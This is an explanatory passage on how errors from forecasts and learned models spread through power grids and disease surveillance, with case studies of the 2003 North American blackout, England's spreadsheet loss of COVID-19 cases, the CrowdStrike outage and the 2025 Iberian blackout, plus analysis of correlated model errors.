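time to notice + time to respond < time to harm

A fast alarm is therefore of little use if the response is slow.

### A low load forecast

Suppose a forecast made at noon on Monday puts Tuesday evening's peak demand at 47,000 megawatts, but the actual peak will be 50,000. The numbers and times here are invented.

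| Time | Who uses the forecast | What they do | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 12:00 | Scheduling software | Schedules plants for 47,000 MW plus 2,500 MW of reserve | A forecast made by another method |
| Monday 18:00 | Duty engineer | Approves the schedule and lets a spare plant start repairs | A newer weather forecast |
| Tuesday 14:00 | Dispatch software | Raises output and starts to use the reserve | Metered demand above the forecast |
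| Tuesday 17:00 | Control-room operator | Buys power from neighbours and asks customers to save | The shrinking reserve |
| Tuesday 18:00 | Control-room operator | Cuts off customers if 500 MW is still missing | Nothing further is needed |

The forecast is 3,000 megawatts too low and the reserve covers 2,500, so the operator is 500 megawatts short. The error shows up in meter readings four hours before the peak. That is enough time to start a gas turbine that needs half an hour, but not a large plant that needs ten hours. To use the large plant, someone would have to notice the error by eight in the morning, when demand may still look normal.

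If the forecast were only 2,000 megawatts too low, the reserve would absorb the error and no customer would notice. But only 500 megawatts of reserve would remain at the peak, so losing a 1,000-megawatt plant would then cause a shortage that the full reserve would have prevented. Analysts should therefore keep tracing an error after an apparently harmless result, to find out what protection it used up.

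### A missed outbreak

When an outbreak scanner discards the only article about a new disease, no one receives an alert, so the trace has to start from what people do without one. Officials may leave a laboratory closed for the weekend, or tell a worried doctor that there are no reports of anything unusual. They may also carry on as before, in which case the effect of the error is that the response an alert would have started does not happen.

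Take an invented outbreak with 10 cases when the article appears and a doubling time of one week. An alert would have led to a phone call, a laboratory test and a response after a week, at 20 cases. Without it, officials learn of the outbreak from clinic reports and respond after five weeks, at 320. In general, a delay of *d* weeks multiplies the number of cases by

2^(d / doubling time)

which for four weeks of delay is 16. If the health department can trace the contacts of 50 new cases a week, the delay also takes the outbreak past the point where tracing alone could contain it. That capacity is the department's version of a reserve.

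This calculation gives an upper estimate, because some clusters die out without any response and officials might have ignored the alert. How long the outbreak goes unnoticed depends on whether a source independent of the scanner exists, such as a laboratory that tests patients for its own reasons and could find the outbreak within days.

### Three lines that share a load

An error on a grid can also leave the system one accident away from collapse while every instrument reads normal. Suppose three equal lines carry power into a city, and each can carry at most 500 megawatts continuously without overheating. The day-ahead forecast puts the total flow at 950 megawatts. The plan passes the N-1 check because losing one line would leave the other two carrying 475 megawatts each.

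The actual flow is 1,200 megawatts. Each of the three lines carries 400, which is 80% of its rating, so no alarm sounds. If one line trips, the other two must carry 600 each. They overheat and fail, and the city loses its supply.

For *n* equal lines with rating *R*, a total flow *F* is safe against the loss of one line if

F / (n − 1) ≤ R

In the example, the N-1 limit is 1,000 megawatts, but the overload alarms don't sound until the flow reaches 1,500. A flow between those two levels breaks the N-1 rule without setting off an alarm, and a forecast error of 250 megawatts was enough to push the flow into that range.

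After the first line trips, the operator may still have a little time. *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (Sevak, Jadhav and Bui, 2026) simulates cascades in rounds, in which a line above 120% of its rating trips at once and a line somewhat below that trips only if the overload lasts two or three rounds. At exactly 120%, the two remaining lines would hold briefly, and cutting 200 megawatts of demand would keep them from tripping, but once a second line has tripped, the operator has to cut 700 megawatts.

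A low forecast can lead to a blackout in the city only if a live check also fails or nobody acts on its warning. Control rooms can repeat the N-1 check on measured flows. A program that reads 400 megawatts on each line will calculate that losing one line would put 600 megawatts on each of the others, and it will warn the operator.

Real networks are more complex than three equal lines. Power divides according to the electrical properties of each path, and the next line to fail may be far from the last. Zhou, Li and Lu (2026), in *Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention*, cite an earlier result that a line's failure is statistically independent of its distance along the network from the previous failure. Engineers who trace an error only to neighbouring lines can therefore miss where it spreads next.

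### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the lost demand at 61,800 megawatts and traces the start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The software that failed that day did not use machine learning.

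The live check failed first. MISO, which oversaw FirstEnergy's area, used a state estimator to feed its N-1 program. At about 12:15 the estimator gave an unusable result because it still treated a failed line in Indiana as working. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to look for the fault, corrected it, and went to lunch without switching them back on. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40. The estimator then failed again because its model was also missing the loss of a line in southern Ohio, which had tripped at 14:02. It did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04. FirstEnergy had its own N-1 program, but its operators did not consult it that afternoon.

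FirstEnergy's alarm program delivered its last valid alarm at 14:14. It then stalled while processing an event, and nothing was set up to report that it had stopped. At 14:41 the server it ran on failed. A backup server took over all the programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server by 15:08 and saw that every process was running. Alarms were still not arriving, but the technicians did not ask the operators about them.

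Until 15:05 the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then a 345-kilovolt line, one of the main routes into the Cleveland area, touched an overgrown tree and tripped while carrying only 44% of its rating. The grid could survive this loss, but it no longer met the N-1 rule, and no alarm sounded. A second main line hit a tree at 15:32 at 88% of its rating, and a third at 15:41 at 93%. Their power moved to smaller lines, which overheated, sagged and began to fail.

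FirstEnergy's operators received several warnings by telephone. American Electric Power called at 14:32 to say that a line the two companies shared had briefly tripped, and called again at 15:19. The operators had no alarm for the trip and saw no problem. A nuclear plant reported voltage spikes. At 15:42 one operator told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

At 16:05:57, another 345-kilovolt line tripped while loaded to more than 120% of its rating. Its protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault, had responded to the high current and low voltage as if a short circuit had caused them. As the surge reached relays elsewhere, they did the same. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The cascade stopped where distance had weakened the swings in voltage and current, and where stronger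 networks could absorb them.

The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the wider blackout. By the test given above, the error was still recoverable at 15:45, about 20 minutes earlier. But FirstEnergy's operators did not try to cut demand, and the company had no automatic scheme for doing so and few switches that they could open remotely.

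Load forecasts by FirstEnergy and two other Midwestern operators were also too low on each of the four days up to the blackout. Early on the afternoon of the blackout, a FirstEnergy operator remarked on a "way bigger load than we thought we would have." The Task Force doesn't count the low forecasts as a cause, since the grid still met the N-1 rule at 15:05, but they could have used up the grid's protection on a slightly worse day.

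### Software as one cause among several

The Task Force groups the causes under four headings: FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own grid, its operators did not know the state of the grid that afternoon, it had let trees grow too tall, and the organisations overseeing the region gave too little help. NERC's final investigation concludes that each cause on its own list was necessary for the blackout. If the trees had been trimmed, the alarm program's failure would probably have remained a tech problem within FirstEnergy. Operators would have learned of the first lost line an hour before the cascade if the alarms had been working.

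NERC also calls the three tree contacts a common-mode failure, because one neglected task brought down all three lines. It considers it extremely unlikely that three such lines would trip at random within half an hour. The N-1 rule gives little protection against a shared cause like this.

Some of this carries over to learned systems. FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy, and used it to dismiss people who were right. People could reason the same way about an outbreak scanner with no alerts or a load forecast that looks ordinary. FirstEnergy's backup server also ran the same stalled program as the main one, just as a second copy of a learned model would have the same blind spots as the first.

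A program that counted alarms could have detected FirstEnergy's alarm failure. NERC notes that on a typical day the company would have received scores of routine alarms in the 90 minutes when none arrived. The same check would detect a scanner that has stopped, since a working scanner that averages ten independent alerts a week has about a 1 in 22,000 chance (e⁻¹⁰) of sending none in a week. But a learned system with a blind spot misses one kind of event while sending its usual number of alerts, so counting them won't reveal the problem. Someone has to compare them with an independent source.

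### England's lost COVID-19 cases

In September 2020, England's public health agency collected positive COVID-19 tests from laboratories and passed them to a central service, whose staff called each patient, asked for recent contacts and told those contacts to stay at home. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work*, describe a failure in this transfer that, again, involved no learned system. The agency used an old spreadsheet format that holds at most 65,536 rows, and the software dropped any cases beyond the last row. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 cases went missing, or 15% to 20% of the total.

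The patients received their results as usual, but the tracing service did not know about the cases, so about 48,000 contacts were not alerted in time. The published figures also looked believable, averaging 4,853 new cases a day in the week before the discovery. After staff found the error on the night of 2 October and added the missing cases, the daily figure rose to 10,436 and then to 21,140, before settling near 11,800.

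Comparing the number of positive tests from the laboratories with the number of cases received by the tracing service would have revealed the loss on the first day. This check would have required no knowledge of spreadsheet formats or epidemics.

Learned systems downstream would have passed the error on. In normal weeks, about 95% of cases appeared in the published data within five days of the test. During the failure, only about 60% did, so the simple nowcast described earlier would have underestimated the total by 37%.

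### How many infections did the error cause?

Fetzer and Graeber tried to measure the harm by comparing districts. The agency had not published where the missing cases were, so they worked it out. For tests taken from 20 to 27 September, they subtracted the number of cases published by 2 October from the number known in mid-November. This gave 7,242 late cases across 315 districts. They then fitted a model of the form

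yᵢₜ = aᵢ + gₜ + b · Mᵢ · Postₜ + controls

where yᵢₜ is the number of new cases per head in district *i* on day *t*, aᵢ allows for lasting differences between districts, gₜ allows for changes that affected the whole country, and Mᵢ is the number of late cases per head. Postₜ is 0 before the failure and 1 from then on. The coefficient *b* therefore measures how much faster cases rose in districts that had lost more of them. The controls compare districts whose epidemics had looked similar up to 20 September.

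The estimate was about 0.6 extra cases a day for each late case, or 25 over six weeks. Several versions of the analysis put the total at 126,836 to 185,188 extra infections and 1,521 to 2,049 extra deaths. Fetzer and Graeber advise against taking these figures at face value, because infections spread between districts and do not grow linearly. The journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021), still describes the evidence as close to that of a randomised trial.

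The error itself weakens the comparison, because districts with more cases in late September had more cases to lose. Suppose two districts each have 100 cases a week until 20 September. The following week, one rises to 200 for reasons unrelated to the error and the other stays at 100. If the spreadsheet drops 40% of each district's cases, they lose 80 and 40. The growing district will probably also have more cases in October, even if contact tracing has no effect, and that difference would appear in the model as an effect of the lost records.

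Fetzer and Graeber anticipated some of this. They tried using the share of cases lost instead of the number, and that share would be 40% in both imaginary districts. They also paired districts that resembled each other on 17 measures, some from the week of the failure. They report that the result held. But they consider the share unreliable in districts with few cases and did not base their main estimate on it.

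Their results show a clear effect on tests taken between 21 and 27 September, which is hard to explain because the first records went missing on the 25th. A contact nobody called that day would have needed several days to infect someone else, who would then have needed time to fall ill and get tested. Such an early effect suggests that rising cases caused some of the lost records, rather than the other way round.

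The estimate is also surprisingly large. Fetzer and Graeber's totals imply that the failure raised later case numbers by 29% to 49%, but a rough calculation gives about 7%. *Contact tracing is an imperfect tool for controlling COVID-19 transmission*, a modelling study, found that well-run tracing could lower *R*, the average number of people each patient infects, by up to 15%. At that limit, a patient whose contacts are not traced would infect 1 / 0.85 = 1.18 times as many people as one whose contacts are. If this applied to one patient in five, *R* would rise by about 3.5%. The failure lasted about a week, or at most two rounds of infection, so later case numbers would be about 7% higher. Local outbreaks could exceed this figure, but it already assumes that nobody ever traced these contacts, when most of the calls were only late.

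Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, had access to the affected records, 15,861 by their count. They followed 15,285 of the affected patients, along with their contacts and their contacts' contacts, and compared them with 43,742 patients from the same days whose records had arrived normally. Tracing took six days instead of three for the affected patients.

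| Outcome | Delayed records | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts traced | 51% | 58% |
| Contacts' contacts infected, outside the household | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Contacts' contacts infected, all settings | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Contacts' contacts admitted to hospital | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Only the first two differences are statistically clear. The delay seems to have led to more infections outside the home, where staying away from others helps most. Among contacts and contacts' contacts outside the household, the higher rates amount to roughly 90 extra recorded infections. Each of those infections would have had to lead to about 1,400 more within weeks to reach even the lower estimate of 126,836.

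This study has gaps too. It covers only contacts whom patients named, so it would miss a large outbreak that began with a stranger in a bar. There were so few deaths that the results are compatible with anything from a tenth to four times the normal risk. Several of the researchers also worked for the agency that succeeded the one responsible for the spreadsheet. Still, they observed the affected people directly, and their finding fits the rough calculation above. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of the evidence, found one natural experiment on a tracing failure. It rates that experiment as high quality and the result as "not suggestive" of an effect, but calls the evidence on contact tracing overall inconclusive. The error probably caused some additional infections, but the six-figure estimate is doubtful.

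People who trace errors in learned systems will face the same difficulty. They can fairly easily establish that an output was wrong and who received it. To find out how much harm it caused, they need a record of which people and decisions the error affected. The agency could answer that question in 2023 only because it had kept such a record.

### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a model's wrong output changes what people do, their actions change the data, and the model later learns from those data. Retraining can then reinforce the error instead of correcting it.

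A hypothetical health department has 1,000 tests a week for two districts, and 5% of the people tested in each are infected. In the first week it happens to send 600 tests to the northern district and 400 to the southern one, and finds 30 cases in the north and 20 in the south. A model trained on case counts then estimates that the north has 60% of the disease and recommends sending 60% of the tests there. The department does so and finds the same counts again. The model's forecasts of case counts are accurate every week, so nothing corrects its estimate, even though the districts are equally affected.

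The loop gets worse if the model favours the leading district more strongly. If it divides the tests in proportion to the square of past cases, the north's share rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96% in successive weeks, and an outbreak in the south could go almost unnoticed. The share of tests that come back positive would reveal the mistake, because it stays at 5% in both districts. The department could also set aside some tests for people chosen at random, whatever the model recommends.

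Outbreak scanners can develop a similar loop. Experts label only the articles that the scanner passes on, and the supplier retrains the scanner on those labels. If the scanner discards every article that uses a local name for a disease, the new training data contain no examples of that name, so the blind spot remains after each update.

England's lost cases offer a partial real example of how an error can alter later data. Fetzer and Graeber found that each late case was associated with 2.7 extra tests a day in the same district. This estimate comes from the same comparison of districts and has the same weaknesses. They suggest that contacts who weren't called were more likely to get tested when they developed mild symptoms, while those who were called were told to stay at home and didn't need a test unless they had symptoms. If so, a failure in tracing changed how many infections appeared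 in the official counts. This would become a feedback loop only if someone used the altered counts to train a model that influenced tracing or testing.

A grid forecast can prevent the event it predicts. In another invented example, a model correctly forecasts demand of 50,000 megawatts on a very cold evening. The operator asks large customers to cut back, they reduce their use by 3,000 megawatts, and the meters record 47,000. A model retrained on that figure forecasts 47,000 for the next such evening. The operator schedules plants to meet that forecast, with 2,000 megawatts in reserve, and doesn't ask customers to cut back. Demand reaches 50,000, and the grid is 1,000 megawatts short.

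The remedy is to add the 3,000 megawatts back before retraining, which requires a good estimate of what customers would have used. That estimate is hardest to make after a blackout. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, about 4.5 million customers in Texas lost power, as Sevak and colleagues recount. Meters at a house without electricity record no demand, however cold it is inside. A load model trained on uncorrected data from those days would predict that extreme cold reduces the need for electricity.

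### How large cascades get

A trace follows one path, but the harm from an error varies enormously with the state of the grid when it happens. Suppose each failed part causes λ further failures on average. As long as λ is below 1, the expected total, including the first, is

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

This gives 2 failures for λ = 0.5, 10 for λ = 0.9 and 100 for λ = 0.99. Heavier loading raises λ because each remaining line has less room for the power that a lost line carried. The same low forecast can therefore lead to far more failures on a day of extreme heat than on a mild day. λ plays the same role as *R* in an epidemic, except that an outbreak often begins with *R* above 1 and keeps growing until people change their behaviour or too few are left to infect.

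Records of real blackouts show the large spread that this arithmetic suggests. Sevak and colleagues summarise earlier statistical studies, which consistently found that blackout sizes follow a power law. This means the number of blackouts larger than a size *s* is proportional to s^(−α), where α is a constant estimated from the records. As *s* grows, that number falls much more slowly than it would under a bell curve or other common distributions, so very large blackouts are more frequent.

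In a decade, a hypothetical grid with α = 1 has 100 blackouts larger than 100 megawatts and 10 larger than 1,000. The power law predicts one larger than 10,000 megawatts per decade. If the numbers fell exponentially, by a factor of ten for every additional 900 megawatts, a blackout that large would occur once in ten billion years. Both curves fit the small blackouts exactly, so an operator whose records contain only small ones cannot tell which applies.

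The average damage from past errors is therefore a poor guide to future damage. In the invented grid, blackouts between 1,000 and 10,000 megawatts contribute about the same total loss as those between 100 and 1,000, although they are a tenth as common. A utility could record the cost of every forecast error for ten years and, by luck, not experience the one event that would have doubled the total. The power law cannot hold at every size, because no blackout can exceed the demand on the connected grid. There have also been too few very large blackouts to measure their frequency well.

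Researchers are training AI systems to predict how far a cascade will go, which could give operators time to cut demand before it spreads. Biswas and Naeini (2026), in *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, combine a language model with a network that represents the layout of the grid. From the first four steps of a simulated cascade, the system predicts which of four size classes it will end in. When trained and tested on the same grid, it had F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.94 and 0.92 out of 1 on two standard test grids. When they trained it on the smaller grid and tested it on the larger one, it was right 72% of the time, and 83% after some adjustment with examples from the larger grid. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 44% of the time, so some of what the system learned applied to the new grid,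 but a utility that builds new lines should expect some loss of accuracy.

These systems learn from simulations because real cascades are too rare. Sevak and colleagues generated 20,000 scenarios for a grid with 118 connection points, and none of the cascades lasted more than two rounds. Biswas and Naeini's simulated cascades run much further, but only through overloaded lines. The 2003 blackout began with trees, a stalled alarm program and lines that tripped well below their ratings. A predictor trained on either set of simulations would have had no examples of that combination.

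## Tracing failures across operators and sectors

An analyst who traces one operator's error forward to its effects can miss the same error at four other operators. Something all five use may have caused a common-mode failure, in which several parts fail at once from one shared cause. To find these failures in advance, analysts have to trace backwards from each system to its suppliers.

### Listing what operators share

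The basic tool is an inventory of every forecast and its backup. This invented one covers two neighbouring grid operators, North and South.

| | North, main forecast | North, backup | South, main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Neural network | Regression | Neural network |
| Vendor | Company P | Own staff | Company Q |
| Training data | North's demand since 2018 | North's demand since 2018 | South's demand since 2019 |
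| Weather feed | Service W | Service W | Service W |
| Cloud service | Cloud X | Own computers | Cloud X |
| Update channel | Automatic, from P | By hand | Automatic, from Q |

The three forecasts have different makers, but a wrong temperature from service W would affect all of them. An outage at cloud X would stop both main forecasts. North's backup would keep running, but it was trained on the same winters as North's main forecast, so it may have the same blind spot for severe cold.

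For each shared entry, the analyst should ask what happens if it stops or if it keeps running but is wrong. Operators usually notice when a feed stops, but a wrong feed can cause errors that go unnoticed at every operator at once. Comparing forecasts with a neighbour won't reveal these errors, because the neighbour's forecast is wrong too.

The list should go at least one supplier further back. If North switched to another weather service, the old and new services might still use learned weather models with the same training data. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists ten such models, all trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) notes that observations poorly constrain some ERA5 variables, such as rainfall. All ten models could therefore have learned the same mistakes.

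### Why a backup can fail with the original

Suppose a system fails in a share p₁ of all hours and its backup in a share p₂, and their failures have a correlation of ρ. Both fail together in a share

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two systems each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once for about one hour a year. With a correlation of 0.3 between their failures, that rises to 27 hours.

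*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of language models that judge whether statements are true. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose slightly. Correlation is only one term in the formula, so a backup model that is less accurate than the original can cancel the benefit of lower correlation.

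They also describe a check that needs no ground truth. An agency could ask two outbreak scanners whether an article reports a new outbreak and, separately, whether it reports none. If both scanners answer yes to both questions, they share an error, whatever the article reports. The check misses the more dangerous cases, where both scanners consistently give the same wrong answer.

### Does one widely used model make errors coincide?

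Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected shock.

In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. If both use the same list, the second firm gets that list's second choice. If they rank candidates independently and disagree about the best one, the second firm still gets its own first choice, which is better on average. In an invented example, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1, and each firm's own ranking is correct 40% of the time and random otherwise. The two hires are then worth 4.44 in total, on average. Each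 firm does better with a shared algorithm that is correct 43% of the time, whatever the other firm does, but if both use it, the average total falls to 4.43.

The loss in this example is tiny, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in a related hiring market. The theorem doesn't apply directly to grid operators, because they don't compete for a single best candidate. The older worry about a shared shock still applies, and its seriousness depends on how often different models make the same mistake.

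*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, answered by 349 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. In the second, answered by 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Operators who each buy the best model available may therefore end up with similar errors.

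Random choice is a lenient baseline because some wrong answers would tempt anyone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which the paper attributes to such answers. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the models was right for 98.4% of the questions when each question is counted separately.

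For *k* models with an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent models that would be worth as much is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.77 among models forecasting world events. By the formula, three such models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1.3 the paper gives.

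Correlations between pairs can still fail to show how often all the systems fail together. For example, suppose three systems face four equally likely kinds of day. In one version, all three fail on the first kind of day, and a different one fails on each of the others. In a second version, none fails on the first kind, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both versions, every system fails half the time and every pair is uncorrelated, but all three fail together on a quarter of days in the first version and never in the second. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore recommends counting joint failures directly. In its own counts, all the models failed together on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics test and on none of the 130 questions in a graduate-level science test.

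These studies cover language models, so their percentages do not apply to load forecasts. Operators can measure how strongly their forecast errors are correlated by comparing past errors for the same hours. They should do this separately for storms, because errors that are unrelated in ordinary weeks may all be in the same direction when one storm covers every grid.

### Five neighbouring grids

Suppose five neighbouring grids each have a load forecast error with a standard deviation of 1,000 megawatts, and they agree to share their reserves. All the numbers are invented except the correlation of 0.77, borrowed from the study of world events for illustration. For *n* grids with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total error is

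σ √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If the errors are independent, some forecasts will be too high when others are too low, so the errors partly cancel and the total has a standard deviation of 2,236 megawatts. If all five use a model that is wrong by the same amount everywhere, the errors don't cancel and the standard deviation is 5,000 megawatts. The planners assume independence and hold two standard deviations of reserve, or 4,472 megawatts. The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

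| Correlation between the grids' errors | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that the reserve is too small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,236 MW | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 3,317 MW | 8.9% |
| 0.77 | 4,517 MW | 16% |
| 1 | 5,000 MW | 19% |

With fully shared errors, the same protection would take 10,000 megawatts. The five grids would need the same total if each kept two standard deviations for itself, so sharing reserves saves nothing. Buying power from neighbours doesn't help either, because they are short at the same time. All five grids are short by more than 1,000 megawatts at once 16% of the time, compared with about 0.01% of the time if the errors are independent.

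Each operator sees the same 1,000-megawatt error in all four rows. No operator could find the problem by testing its own forecast, so someone has to collect all five sets of errors.

### The case for sharing a model

A shared model may be more accurate, and the gain could outweigh the lost independence. In the example, a shared model produces a smaller total error than five independent ones if its standard deviation for each grid is below 447 megawatts, since 5 × 447 is about 2,236. That would mean cutting each grid's error by more than half. But separate models trained on similar data may not be independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the shared model's standard deviation only has to be below 903 megawatts, an improvement of about 10%.

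Hedden and Raghavan (2026) go further in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* and argue that everyone can share an ensemble of all the separate algorithms and do at least as well as before. This holds in the example. If every grid uses the average of five models with independent errors, the standard deviation of each grid's error falls from 1,000 to 447 megawatts. The standard deviation of the region's total error stays at 2,236 megawatts, even if each model is wrong by the same amount everywhere.

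This reply is strong on accuracy, and it suggests regulators should not simply require every operator to buy a different model. But the ensemble loses its advantage if its five models share a blind spot. It would also be a single product, probably with one supplier and one update channel, and a fault there could stop all five models at once.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers running its Falcon software. A programming error made them crash and restart. The fault was in ordinary software, not a learned system. Technicians had to repair each computer in person, so some organisations were down for days. The failure hit airlines, banks, government agencies and hospitals, which had little else in common, because their computers received the same file at the same time.

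*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports how the outage affected hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues had a record of the effect because they were already scanning hospital networks to detect ransomware. They counted how many of each hospital's internet addresses responded and flagged a disruption when the count moved at least two standard deviations from its level in the previous two weeks. They also tested the connections through which hospitals exchange patient records.

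The scans detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly relevant to patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical images and health records. Among the outages whose length could be measured, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

The scans could not show whether staff had worked around an outage, and the study did not measure harm to patients. A threshold of two standard deviations will flag some hospitals even on a normal day. But the record connections had 128 outages on the day studied, compared with an average of six a day in the preceding two weeks, so chance can't explain most of the disruption. The study covers only hospitals that use Epic health record software.

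If a vendor sent all its customers an updated load forecasting model with a blind spot for frost, the fault would be harder to notice than a computer crash. Every computer would keep running, and the first sign of trouble might be a shortage across several grids on the same cold morning.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 at 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E on the official investigation, describes it as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. The 49-member panel found no single cause.

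Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage, so some equipment has to absorb the excess. Lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they absorb. In Spain, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required.

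Half an hour before the blackout, power and voltage began to oscillate. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes the first oscillation to a malfunction in the controls of one solar plant. Operators stopped this oscillation and a second one by reconnecting ten high-voltage lines and reducing exports to France, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Shunt reactors would have lowered it, but staff had to switch them on by hand, and about 42% of the reactor capacity was still unconnected at 12:32.

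At 12:32:57, a group of plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Groups producing 727 and 928 megawatts followed within 20 seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants shut down. Automatic defences then cut off customers to make up for the lost generation, which, according to Bialek, raised the voltage again. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and the peninsula's grid collapsed.

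The panel's briefing doesn't list a learned system among the causes of the collapse, and nothing else published points to one. The known causes are enough to explain the collapse, although the record has gaps. The owners of some plants that shut down early had no fault recordings, according to the full report, quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists too little automation among the problems, since nobody could have switched the remaining reactors by hand in 20 seconds.

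The blackout was a cascade that included a common-mode failure. Many plants followed the same fixed ratio, and many had protective settings unsuited to the grid, so they responded to the same high voltage in the same harmful way. An inventory of shared items should therefore include control rules and protective settings as well as software.

### From electricity to telephones and hospitals

Telephone networks, water pumps and hospitals all need electricity, and most have backup power that lasts for a limited time. In the blackout, power took up to 12 hours to return in Portugal and 16 in Spain. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that portable oxygen machines for patients at home run for two to eight hours on a battery. Backup power at mobile phone masts lasted for different lengths of time, and in some areas calls to the emergency number 112 did not connect.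 No Spanish ambulance service had a plan for a blackout, and most petrol stations could not pump the fuel that ambulances needed.

Hospitals mostly kept their diagnostic equipment running on generators, but they had trouble reaching off-duty staff, and many patients arrived because they needed power for devices they used at home. Water utilities also need electricity to run their pumps. Hospitals use water for cleaning and dialysis, so even a hospital with a working generator can get into trouble once local water tanks are empty. Grid operators, in turn, need telephones and data links. heise online reports that communication problems between network companies and large customers made it harder to restore power.

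Officials confirmed seven deaths from the blackout in Spain and one in Portugal. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) compared all deaths with the number expected from earlier years, the temperature and other factors. They estimate 167 additional deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300, mostly among women over 84. They found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. The increase in Spain may not show over the week because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or because random variation over seven days hid it. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had used Spain's mortality monitoring to reach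 a similar estimate of 147, but with an interval of −35 to 330. The blackout probably killed many more people than the official count, but the number is very uncertain.

A blackout can also mislead disease surveillance. In the Spanish region of Asturias, emergency calls fell slightly during the outage, possibly because people could not get through. A model that estimates illness from such calls would have shown a drop in illness. Neither the model nor the call centre would have been faulty, so an analyst who traced errors only within the health sector would not find the cause.

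A backup can depend on the same grid as the system it replaces, as internet traffic showed during the Iberian blackout. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, report that traffic fell by 33% to 70% at four major Iberian internet exchanges, where networks pass data to one another. Data centres kept running, so much of the drop presumably came from customers without power. The industry standard requires 12 hours of backup fuel, but the Spanish grid took 16 hours to recover fully.

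One study mapped 552 buildings that house European internet exchanges and linked each to its likely substations. When a site fails, its traffic mostly moves to nearby sites, which often depend on the same grid. In a test where four metropolitan areas lost power together, 7% to 40% of the monitored addresses in each area were first rerouted to another of the four. In a simulation, losing the 5% most central substations directly cut power to only 0.1% of the exchanges' sites, but 9% to 52% lost power once the grid had split into separate islands. The range is wide because nobody can know in advance which islands would keep their power.

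### Models of interdependent networks

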